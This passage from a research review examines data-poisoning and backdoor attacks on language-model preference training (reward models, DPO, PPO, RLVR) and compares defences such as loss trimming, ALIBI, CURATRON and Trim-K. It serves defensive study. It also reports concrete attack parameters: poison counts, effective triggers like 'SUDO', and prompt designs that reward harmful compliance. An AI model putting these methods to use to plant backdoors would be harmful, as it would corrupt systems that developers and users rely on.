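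The order of the training stages affects whether a backdoor survives. A clean round of DPO between fine-tuning and PPO largely removed the fine-tuning backdoor, and PPO with a poisoned reward model did not restore it. But a backdoor planted during DPO persisted through PPO with a poisoned reward model. Two attackers with different triggers did not help each other in this way, and the trigger from the later stage had the stronger effect.

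A developer who tests each stage separately could therefore miss the danger. The sceptic is right that a poisoned reward model may do little by itself, but this is weak reassurance if the same untrusted source supplies data for several stages.

### Rewards without preference labels

When GRPO scores responses by a fixed rule, there is no reward model for false preference labels to corrupt. The algorithm samples a group of responses to the same task, scores each one by the rule, and makes the better ones more likely.

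The tasks themselves can still contain poison. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) attached harmful requests to ordinary maths, science and coding problems. They worded the prompts so that a response that refused ended before the solution, while one that complied went on to solve the problem. The checking program checked only the solution, so it rewarded compliance and penalised refusal even though it worked as intended.

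About 200 of these tasks, roughly 2% of the training data, were enough to raise the share of triggered harmful requests that produced harmful answers. Across five models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, that share rose from 9–25% to 60–76%. Safety on prompts without the trigger stayed close to that of models trained on clean data.

Exploration was again essential because GRPO compares each score with the average of its group. If all eight responses refuse, their scores are equal and the policy learns nothing. Guo and colleagues therefore used other models to find tasks on which some responses complied and others refused. Although checked rewards protect against false preferences, a policy can still learn harmful behaviour from a correct score.

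### What a higher threshold leaves unexplained

Even if 5% were the true threshold for every policy, it would be only a fifth of the 25% in the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues, and a tenth of the 50% for hostile voters. Policy training also has no counterpart in ranking theory. The theorems concern the accuracy of scores, which the reward model supplies in RLHF. A policy's failure to learn from false scores may keep users safe, but it doesn't correct the scores.

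The protection also depends partly on how rarely the policy produces the rewarded behaviour, so longer training and more samples per prompt can weaken it. Rando and Tramèr saw this when a second pass of PPO made the 3% attack work.

Pathmanathan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that something besides policy training is involved. They also tried to make Mistral 7B generally harmful without a trigger, by flipping labels on unaltered prompts. They had to flip about 25% of the data when they selected the comparisons, and about 50% when they chose them at random. These figures match the thresholds from ranking theory partly by coincidence, since they are shares of all comparisons, not of pairs per item or of voters. At 50%, random flips leave no information in the labels, so the model may have failed to learn safe behaviour. But the attacks with a trigger needed far less poison under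 the same DPO training, so policy training cannot account for the difference.

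## Whether the share or the number of poisoned comparisons matters

Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack used 212 poisoned comparisons, 0.5% of the dataset. A developer can weaken such an attack by collecting more honest data if its success depends on the share of poisoned comparisons, but more honest data may not help if it depends on their number. Ranking thresholds are shares, so an adversary who needs 51 of an item's 100 comparisons would need 501 of 1,000. On the capacity view, a large enough number of poisoned comparisons works however much clean data the developer adds.

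### Why the capacity view predicts a fixed number

Manoj and Blum prove that an attack can succeed against a model class with room for one extra pattern (a memorization capacity of at least one) if the number of poisoned examples is at least a constant times

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

V is the VC dimension, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. The size of the clean dataset does not appear in the formula.

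The reason is easiest to see with a finite class of N classifiers. The learner picks one that makes no errors on the combined data, and the spare capacity guarantees that at least one exists. Call a classifier resistant if it ignores the trigger on more than a share ε of triggered inputs. A resistant classifier fits m random poisoned examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any of the N classifiers is resistant and still fits them all is therefore at most N · e^(−εm). This falls to δ when

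m = (log N + log(1/δ)) / ε

With a million classifiers, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, 169 poisoned examples are enough. Clean data can rule out more classifiers, but it never rules out the one that combines the true rule with the attacker's. It also cannot make a resistant classifier fit the poison.

The theorem gives a sufficient number, which for a large neural network would be far higher than 212. It also assumes labels without noise. The two-parameter reward function from earlier leads to the same conclusion with noisy labels, because only comparisons with the trigger affect b, the trigger's weight.

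Regularisation can change this. A penalty of (λ/2)b² on the total loss required more than 2.2λ poisoned comparisons, whatever the size of the dataset. But developers usually minimise the average loss, and a fixed penalty on the average is equivalent to a penalty on the total that grows in proportion to the dataset, so the attacker needs a fixed share of the comparisons. With a penalty of 0.001 on the average, that share is 0.22%, which is 94 of 42,530 comparisons or 936 of 425,300. This calculation assumes that training reaches the minimum of the loss, which may not happen in a single pass through the data.

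The table extends each view to larger datasets that contain the same 212 poisoned comparisons.

| View | 42,530 comparisons (0.5%) | 425,300 comparisons (0.05%) | 4.25 million comparisons (0.005%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall share matters | Trigger reverses most judgements | Much weaker effect | Almost no effect |
| Narrow target | Trigger reverses most judgements | Same effect if the trigger is absent from the added data | Same effect if the trigger is absent from the added data |
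| Spare capacity | Trigger reverses most judgements | Same effect | Same effect |
| No limit on the reward | Trigger reverses most judgements | Same effect, unless the limits on training tighten as data grow | Same effect, unless the limits on training tighten as data grow |
| Gap overstated | Reward model changes, policy barely does | Policy barely changes | Policy barely changes |

The narrow-target and capacity views make the same prediction for a secret trigger but different predictions when the trigger is an ordinary phrase. If one honest prompt in 1,000 contains the phrase, the three datasets hold about 42, 425 and 4,250 honest comparisons with it, and the local poison rate falls from 83% to 33% to 5%. The same dilution would affect an attack without a trigger, such as promoting one response, if the added data contained more honest comparisons involving that response or its near-copies.

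### Experiments on documents and example answers

The best-known evidence for a fixed number comes from pretraining, when a language model first learns to predict text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, a standard amount. To make the models produce gibberish after a trigger, the researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a short piece of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

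The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, with 600 million, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The attack counted as a success if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose by at least 50, and with 250 documents it rose by more than 200.

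In these runs, larger models were trained on more text. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might offset any dilution from the extra text. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the standard amount of text. The attack was about equally effective across this fourfold range. They trained 72 models in all, three for each combination of settings.

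They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch to German after a trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The poisoned examples made up less than 0.1% of the largest dataset.

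Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to the Llama results, in which n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86ᵏ)

According to this formula, an attack on a dataset of 100,000 examples needs only three or four more poisoned examples than an attack on a dataset of 1,000 to reach the same success rate. They warn that other formulas could fit the data equally well, so extending this one to millions of examples would be unwise.

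The added data in the Llama experiment were harmless instructions. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, so half of the harmful requests were poisoned at every dataset size. The experiment shows that unrelated data do not dilute the attack, but it does not test the effect of adding more refusals.

The required number also depends on the learning rate. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the rate by a factor of 16 raised the number from 20 to 90. The order of the data mattered too. When all the poisoned data came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero.

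*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that needed far more poison, one that makes a language-model agent secretly call a software tool. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Clean data kept the backdoor hidden by teaching the model to behave normally without the trigger, but did not prevent it. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to create the backdoor and at least as many clean ones to hide it.

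Even when the share and number of poisoned examples are fixed, the poisoning's effect can depend on the clean examples. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning*, every dataset had 200 poisoned and 4,800 clean examples. The model learned the attacker's behaviour when the clean examples were of the same kind as the poisoned ones, but almost never did when the clean examples were general instructions.

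### Why a comparison differs from a document

A poisoned document shows the model what to write after the trigger. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, each document contained 400 to 900 random tokens after the trigger, so 250 documents provided about 160,000 next-token examples. The 212 comparisons of Rando and Tramèr provided only one label each.

A comparison also gives only relative information, so a reward model has to learn that the trigger changes which kind of response is better. With DPO, even a policy that learns this preference may rarely generate the preferred kind of response, as in the experiments with criticism of AI in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. Fine-tuning on example answers is closer to preference learning in how much data it uses, but it too trains the model to imitate a given text.

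These differences could change how many poisoned comparisons an attacker needs, but that number might still not depend on the size of the dataset. The pretraining results make it plausible that a fixed number of poisoned comparisons is enough for preference data, but they do not establish it.

### PoisonBench and datasets of fixed size

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test on preference data, *PoisonBench*. They used DPO to train 22 language models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and tried two kinds of attack. In both, the trigger was the question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt.

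Their content-injection attack was designed to make models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The researchers had another language model work the target into the preferred response in 3% of the Anthropic comparisons. Averaged over the four targets, the increase in the share of answers that mentioned the target after the trigger ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B.

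Their alignment-deterioration attack was meant to make answers worse in one respect. It reversed labels in 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The trigger lowered helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but honesty scores by no more than 12. In both attacks, most models behaved almost normally without the trigger.

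Vulnerability did not consistently rise or fall with model size. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average success of content injection rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In the Llama 2 family, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion. All of these models trained on the same number and share of poisoned comparisons, so neither the number nor the share can explain the differences.

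The choice of trigger mattered just as much. On Llama 3 8B, the Tesla attack raised mentions of Tesla by 6 points with the trigger "What do you think?", by 7 with "please" and by 97 with "SUDO". Fu and colleagues observe that triggers that don't fit their context tend to work better. The local poison rate may explain this, since honest prompts often contain "please" but almost never "SUDO". A backdoor could also extend to triggers absent from the training data. When the poisoned prompts gave the current year as 2024 or 2025 and the clean ones gave it as 2022 or 2023, the models' answers were also less helpful on prompts that gave it as 2026 or 2027.

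To measure the effect of the poison rate, Fu and colleagues varied it from 0.01% to 5%. They report a log-linear relationship, meaning that the logarithm of the frequency f of the target name rises in a straight line with the poison rate r. For Tesla and Qwen-1.5-14B, they fitted

log f = 154r − 7.36

Each additional percentage point of poison therefore multiplies the frequency by about 4.7. Fu and colleagues' equation gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poison, 0.14% at a poison rate of 0.5% and 0.3% at 1%, which does not support their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can have a large effect. The equation is only a rough guide, because at 3% it gives 6%, far below the increase of 65 points in the main experiment, and at 5% it gives an impossible 140%.

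This experiment cannot show whether the share or the number of poisoned comparisons matters. If k of the dataset's n comparisons are poisoned, the share is r = k/n. With n fixed at 100,000, for example, 154r equals 0.00154k, so a rule based on the share and a rule based on the number fit the results equally well. Their predictions differ only when n changes. Rando and Tramèr's tests on reward models have the same problem because they used one dataset throughout. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) has it too, because every fine-tuning dataset had 5,000 examples.

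Rando and Tramèr nevertheless conclude from their policy training that the share matters more. Two passes of PPO at a 3% poison rate exposed the policy to about 2,550 triggered prompts, counting repeats, while one pass at 5% exposed it to about 2,130. Yet the backdoor was weaker at 3%. This is weak evidence, because training twice on one prompt is not the same as training on two different prompts. The reward model for the 3% run was also trained on fewer poisoned comparisons, so it may have rewarded harmful answers less strongly.

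### An experiment that could separate them

No published experiment appears to have kept the number of poisoned preference comparisons fixed while increasing the clean data. The closest evidence comes from Baumgärtner and colleagues, who inserted 2,000 poisoned pairs into an Anthropic dataset and 3,500 into a Reddit dataset eight times as large. The resulting reward models had a similar preference for the poisoned replies, which looks more like an effect of the number of poisoned pairs than of their share. But the datasets differed in many other ways, and the reward model trained on unpoisoned Reddit data already preferred most of the poisoned replies.

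One direct test would be to train reward models on 42,530, 425,300 and 4.25 million comparisons, including the same 212 poisoned ones each time. A parallel set of runs would keep the poisoned share at 0.5%, with 212, about 2,130 and about 21,300 poisoned comparisons. Every run would start from the same model and go through the data once, with the poisoned comparisons placed at random. The learning rate and any penalty on the weights would also have to stay the same, since both could affect the result.

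If the number matters, the 7B model's accuracy with the trigger should stay near Rando and Tramèr's 42.5% in all the runs with 212 poisoned comparisons. If the share matters, accuracy should rise towards 73% in those runs as the clean data grow, but stay near 42.5% in the runs with a fixed share. With 2,200 test pairs, the sampling error is about one percentage point, so a difference this large would be easy to detect. Ruling out chance differences in training would still require several runs per setting.

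Experiments should also vary the kind of clean data. One version would add comparisons about harmful requests, another would add comparisons about unrelated topics, and a third would include the trigger with honest labels at a fixed rate. If the narrow-target view is right, only the third would dilute the attack. A further test would use an attack that promotes a single response without a trigger, because ordinary clean data can contradict that poison directly.

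Researchers could run a smaller, inexpensive version of this test by keeping the 212 poisoned comparisons and reducing the Anthropic dataset to 4,253 comparisons, which would raise the poison rate to 5%. If the number of poisoned comparisons matters rather than their share, the trigger should have about the same effect as it did at 0.5%.

### How much a few annotators could supply

An attacker's budget often limits the number of comparisons they can poison rather than the share. Wu and colleagues let their attacker flip only a fixed number of labels, since creating false accounts or bribing annotators costs money. If a fixed number is enough for an attack to succeed, the attack costs no more on a larger dataset.

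An annotator inside the project, by contrast, may supply more comparisons as the dataset grows. The estimate that four annotators could supply nearly 6% of an open dataset is based on *BeaverTails*, for which Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired just over 70 people to make about 362,000 comparisons of how harmless two responses are. If everyone did equal work, four people would supply about 20,700 comparisons. One person would supply about 5,200, which is 24 times as many as Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack used.

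One annotator can influence a large share of a dataset's labels. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) reports that a single annotator contributed to about 28% of the final labels in a dataset of toxic text, although that dataset did not contain preference comparisons.

Hiring more annotators reduces each one's share of the comparisons, but an attacker may still supply enough poisoned comparisons to bias the reward model. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset with 3,603 annotators, who made a median of 67 comparisons each. Four typical annotators, about 0.1% of the workforce, would together supply more than 212 comparisons. The large workforce offers good protection against four attackers if only the share of poisoned comparisons matters, but it may offer very little if the number matters.

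Checking the labels helps only if reviewers can recognise false ones. A quality-control team re-evaluated the BeaverTails annotations, but annotators agreed on which response was more harmless only 61% of the time. With that much disagreement, a single false label is hard to tell from an honest difference of opinion.

The division of work also limits what an attacker can do. The BeaverTails annotators ranked responses to prompts from existing datasets, so they could flip labels but not insert a trigger. In the Anthropic data, the same person wrote the prompt and chose the better response. Rando and Tramèr suggest giving these tasks to different people. If 6% of annotators were hostile and the developer assigned the tasks at random, hostile annotators would judge only about 6% of the prompts with the trigger, which would reduce the poison rate among those prompts from 100% to about 6%.

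## Whether robust training restores the promised tolerance

The attacks and the theorems mostly concern different estimators. Researchers attacked reward models trained by ordinary maximum likelihood, while the highest corruption thresholds in ranking theory apply to methods built to resist corruption, such as Datar and colleagues' filter for hostile voters. The guarantees for ordinary ranking methods such as Rank Centrality are much weaker. Training reward models with corruption-resistant methods might therefore close part of the gap.

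### Removing suspicious comparisons

Loss trimming is the simplest remedy. In the version that Wu and colleagues tested, the developer trains a reward model on all the data, removes the comparisons with the highest loss, and trains a second model on the rest. They removed 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker had flipped, so the developer needs a good estimate of how many were flipped. The method also relies on false labels being hard to fit.

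The two-parameter reward function from earlier shows how this can fail. After training on 212 poisoned comparisons, it gives the harmful response a 75% chance of winning when the trigger is present. The harmful response won 159 of the poisoned comparisons, so each of these has a loss of only 0.29, the same as an honest comparison that the safer response won. About 10,580 honest comparisons in which annotators picked the more harmful response have the highest loss, 1.39, as do the 53 poisoned ones that the safer response won. If the developer removes 318 of these high-loss comparisons at random, only one or two will be poisoned. Removing those slightly strengthens the backdoor, because they contain the trigger but favour the safer response.

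A less flexible model would not help much. Without the interaction term, the 159 poisoned comparisons would have a high loss, but so would the roughly 10,580 honest ones in which the harmful response won, and removing 318 comparisons would catch about five of the poisoned ones. A network that fits every training label gives every comparison a low loss. Trimming works best when honest people nearly always agree and the model cannot fit the exceptions. Mandal and colleagues' guarantee for trimmed likelihood assumes fixed features and limits the size of the weights.

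Spectral outlier removal detects unusual inputs instead of high losses. Wu and colleagues represented each comparison as a list of numbers, with the winning response before the losing one. The method finds the direction in which these lists vary most and removes the comparisons that lie furthest along it. It works if the poisoned comparisons form a group far from the rest.

A small group of data points stands out only if it is very far from the rest. If the honest data have a variance of 1 in every direction, a group that makes up 0.3% of the data must lie about 18 standard deviations from the rest to double the variance in its direction. Label flips are unlikely to produce such a group, because they only swap the order of two ordinary responses.

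### Correcting for random errors

Noise-corrected losses keep every comparison but adjust for the expected share of false labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has the same independent chance ε of being reversed, and that the developer knows ε. Let L be the loss on a comparison as recorded, and L′ the loss it would have with the label reversed. The corrected loss is

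((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

In the coffee-stain example, the loss was 0.20 with the true label and 1.70 with the reversed one. With ε = 20%, the corrected losses are −0.30 for the true label and 2.20 for the reversed one. The true label appears 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.30) + 0.2 × 2.20 = 0.20, which equals the loss on clean data.

This cancellation fails if an attacker chooses which labels to flip. The correction strengthens the pull towards every recorded label by ε/(1 − 2ε), whether the label is true or false. In the two-parameter example, the safer response won 25% of the comparisons with the trigger. Ordinary training reproduces that figure, but a correction for 20% noise lowers the safer response's estimated chance to

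(0.25 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.40) = 8.3%

The correction therefore strengthens the backdoor. With ε set to the true overall poison rate of 0.5%, the effect is small but still in the wrong direction (24.7%).

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the method works for log-linear policies with good coverage, but it needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data. At 40% noise it needs 25 times as much, the same factor as for voters who invert their preferences. For neural policies, their bound includes an error that does not disappear as the data grow.

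The researchers trained GPT-2 Large, an older language model, to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of which they reversed at random. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 on this data and the corrected version scored 0.99, the same as DPO with clean data. A reward model followed by PPO scored 0.94 with the correction and 0.78 without it. This is good evidence that the method handles careless annotators, but the experiment didn't test deliberate attacks.

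### Limiting the influence of one label

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. It is meant to keep people's data secret, but the limit also applies to false records. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (Malek, Mironov and colleagues, 2021) introduced ALIBI, a method that provides this protection for labels. ALIBI guarantees that changing one label multiplies the probability of any training outcome by at most e^α, where a smaller α means stronger protection.

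ALIBI writes each label as a pair of numbers, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and adds random noise to both. With α = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the original label is hard to identify. During training, ALIBI uses Bayes' rule to combine the noisy label with the model's current prediction, and trains the model on the resulting probability. One label can shift the log-odds of this probability by at most α. Suppose the reward model scores the helpful coffee-stain answer 1.5 higher than the curt one, and the recorded label is false. With α = 1, the label can lower the log-odds from 1.5 to no less than 0.5, so the model trains towards a probability of at least 62% for the helpful answer.

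The guarantee holds for any kind of model, including a neural network, because the noise is added before training. But it weakens quickly as the attacker flips more labels, since k flips can multiply a probability by e^(kα). If a response has a 0.1% chance of scoring highest after clean training, then with α = 1, six flips could raise that chance to 40%, and after seven the guarantee no longer limits it. Keeping the chance below one half after 90 flips would require an α of about 0.07.

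Such strong protection would reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten categories, ALIBI reached 94.0% accuracy with α = 8 but only 71.0% with α = 1. A flexible network can also learn a false label gradually, because each pass through the data starts from the prediction the previous pass shifted. When Malek and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 1,000 images, networks trained with weaker protection memorised enough of the false labels for an attacker to recover many of them.

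### Using redundant comparisons

*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) applies ranking theory to the data before language-model training. For each prompt, it puts the log-odds of every pair of responses in a table. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each entry is the difference between two scores, so the table has rank at most 2. With 15 responses, it has 105 distinct pairs but only 14 free parameters. The algorithm splits the recorded table into a low-rank table and one that is zero almost everywhere, which should contain the false entries.

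Their theorem allows at most n/(1024μ²) false entries for each of n responses, where μ is at least 1 and grows if a few responses dominate the table. At best, the guarantee covers 0.1% of each response's comparisons, so a prompt needs more than a thousand responses before it covers even one false entry per response. In simulations with 15 responses to one prompt, however, the algorithm recovered the original table exactly after random corruption of 10% of the comparisons. It tolerated 40% after the researchers added 15 artificial responses that they assumed were worse than all the real ones.

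Nguyen and colleagues also tested a deliberate attack. They took responses from 34 language models to 80 prompts, added five dismissive answers to each prompt, and altered the comparisons so that these answers ranked highest. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the corrupted data with DPO gave dismissive answers and won none of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on a standard benchmark. When trained on data the algorithm had repaired, the model won 10.8%, compared with 8.2% when trained on the original data.

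The attack was easy to detect because the false entries did not fit any set of scores. In Agarwal and colleagues' five-item example, the false labels fitted a wrong set of scores perfectly, so this algorithm would accept them. Ordinary preference data are a harder case because they often contain only two responses per prompt. The table then holds a single number, and any value fits some set of scores. The guarantee also covers only the responses in the table, not what a reward model learns from them about new prompts.

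Having several people judge each pair creates redundancy even when there are only two responses to compare. Wu and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. If 4 of 70 annotators are hostile and five people chosen at random judge each pair, hostile voters would form a majority on only 0.07% of pairs, or about 30 out of 42,530. They could still change the result on other pairs, because honest voters who are right three times in four will sometimes disagree with each other.

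| Hostile voters among the five | Share of pairs | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 10% |
| 1 | 24% | 26% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 58% |
| 3 or more | 0.07% | 100% |

About 15% of the final labels would be wrong overall. If voters cannot choose which pairs they judge, the same error rate applies to prompts with a trigger, so the safer response would still win most of those comparisons. That is a large improvement on a local poison rate of 100%, though it requires five times as many votes. Voting protects only the labels, not the texts being compared, so it would not stop Duan and colleagues' attack, in which annotators honestly preferred the attacker's image.

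### Defences against Wu and colleagues' attacks

Wu and colleagues tested loss trimming, spectral outlier removal and ALIBI against their most effective attacks. In a single run on the language-model reward at a 0.3% poison rate, none of the three had a significant effect, and both promotion and demotion remained close to 100% successful. They tested a fourth defence, Meta-Sift, only on other tasks, because its repeated rounds of training needed too much compute here.

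ALIBI did better elsewhere. On the Amazon product reviews at a 10% poison rate, it cut the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%, and of demotion attacks from 100% to about 40%. The other two defences did little there. ALIBI also weakened the attacks in two of the three simulated-robot tasks. In the video games, ALIBI was the most effective defence overall, loss trimming was usually close behind, and spectral removal was the least effective.

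ALIBI's failure at the much lower poison rate may be due to repetition in the language-model data. ALIBI limits the influence of each label, but the effects of false labels on many near-copies of the same response add up. Loss trimming has a similar problem, since a model can fit those labels together. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

These experiments are strong evidence that standard defences are unreliable for reward models, especially as the attacker didn't try to evade them. The results don't contradict ranking theory, because none of the three defences has a guarantee that covers 90 coordinated flips in a neural reward model.

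### Robust DPO in October 2026

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence designed specifically for deliberate attacks. In a log-linear policy, each label flip changes the slope of the loss by a fixed amount, which the developer can calculate from the two responses alone. An attacker who only flips labels therefore cannot disguise it. The defence, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons whose flips would have the largest effect, whether or not they look suspicious. A softer version gives them less weight instead.

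The guarantee covers any attack with at most K flips, even by someone who knows the defence. It limits how far the attack can move the policy's weights from the result of clean training, but the limit is loose. The experiments used 384 features, and clean training moved the weights a distance of about 20. If training can change the weights in all 384 directions, the explicit bound with 1% of labels flipped is at least about 23, so the guarantee does not rule out an attack that undoes everything the policy learned.

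Yang and colleagues tested their methods on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data, with 30% of the labels flipped. They flipped labels at random, flipped the comparisons with the largest effect, or chose flips to steer the policy towards the opposite of what it would learn from clean data. The table gives the KL divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learned on clean data, so lower is better.

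| Training method | Clean data | Random flips | Largest-effect flips | Steered flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-corrected loss | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Less weight for high-loss comparisons (DR-DPO) | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty on distance from the reference model | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
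| Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Wasserstein DPO, designed for changes in the population | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The noise-corrected loss was the best method against random flips, but against steered flips it was the worst and did far more harm than using no defence. Giving less weight to high-loss comparisons, a gentler form of loss trimming, failed in the same way. Once the policy starts to fit the attacker's labels, honest comparisons that contradict them have a high loss, so they lose influence.

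Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that Trim-K removes. Against the steered attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons, along with many honest ones, and did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. The methods that held up best against that attack all kept the policy from moving far, but this worsened their results on clean data. Even without an attack, Wasserstein DPO ended up almost as far from the clean result as it did with one.

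Trim-K's divergence on clean data is zero when the developer knows there is no attack. When the developer wrongly prepared for 30% false labels, it was 0.018, or 0.007 with the softer version. In further tests on three datasets, the versions with a penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of labels were false, but at lower rates the defence could do more harm than the attack. The poison rates that matter for reward models are much lower still.

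The study also measures only the average change in the policy. The steered attack targets a particular policy, which differs from the clean one on prompts of every kind. A backdoor that affects one prompt in 100,000 would barely change any figure in the table.

Experiments with neural reward models show the same contrast between random and chosen flips. In *SAFER*, randomly flipping 5% of the labels left a 1-billion-parameter reward model's safety score at 92.8, compared with 92.3 without poison. Flipping the 5% of comparisons with the strongest safety features lowered it to 71.8, and flipping only 0.5% lowered it to 83.1. The paper also tests a filter that removes comparisons whose labels seem to favour unsafe responses. Removing 4% of the data this way raised the safety score to 94.2 and slightly raised the model's score on ordinary chat. This test used the original dataset, so it shows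 that the filter can improve existing data but doesn't show whether it can stop an attack.

### A test that would settle the question

| Defence | Corruption it can handle in principle | Guarantee for a neural reward model | Tested against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss trimming | False labels that remain hard to fit | None without fixed features and limited weights | Targeted flips |
| Spectral removal | A poisoned group far from the other data | None unless the group is far enough away | Targeted flips |
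| Noise-corrected loss | Independent flips at a known rate | An error remains however much data there is | Random and steered flips |
| ALIBI | A change to any one label | Yes, but it soon becomes useless as flips accumulate | Targeted flips |
| CURATRON | A few false entries per response | Covers the repaired table only | Random errors and injected responses |
| Repeated votes | A hostile minority on each pair | Covers the labels only | No attack in these studies |
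| Trim-K | Any K flips | None, because the proof needs a log-linear policy | Random, largest-effect and steered flips |
| *SAFER* filter | Labels that conflict with safety features | None | Unpoisoned data |

None of these experiments attacked a robust neural reward model at a poison rate below its own proven threshold. Mandal and colleagues' trimmed likelihood would suit such a test because it has a stated threshold and needs only fixed features. Researchers could freeze a trained reward network and reduce its output to about 20 features, one of which registers a trigger's effect. Coverage could then be as high as 0.2, for a threshold of up to 4%. If the measured coverage were 0.05, the threshold would be 1%.

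The attacker, who should know the defence, would then corrupt 0.5% of the comparisons in one set of runs and 2% in another. The attacks should include random flips, flips on near-copies of one response, and a trigger. For the trigger, coverage of 0.05 requires at least 5% of the honest comparisons to contain it. A second version, with the trigger absent from the honest comparisons, would show what happens when the guarantee does not apply. Each attack needs several runs and a control that uses ordinary maximum likelihood on the same features.

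The researchers should report accuracy separately for ordinary comparisons and for the attacker's target, and compare both with the results of clean training. They should also check whether trimming removes rare but genuine preferences, and repeat the experiment with the whole network trained on the poisoned data.

If ordinary training fails on the target below the threshold and the robust method does not, the choice of estimator explains part of the gap. If both succeed, the fixed features and good coverage probably protect the model. A robust method that stays accurate on average but fails on the target would support the narrow-target view. If the protection disappears only when the whole network is trained, the likely cause is the network's flexibility or its unbounded reward.
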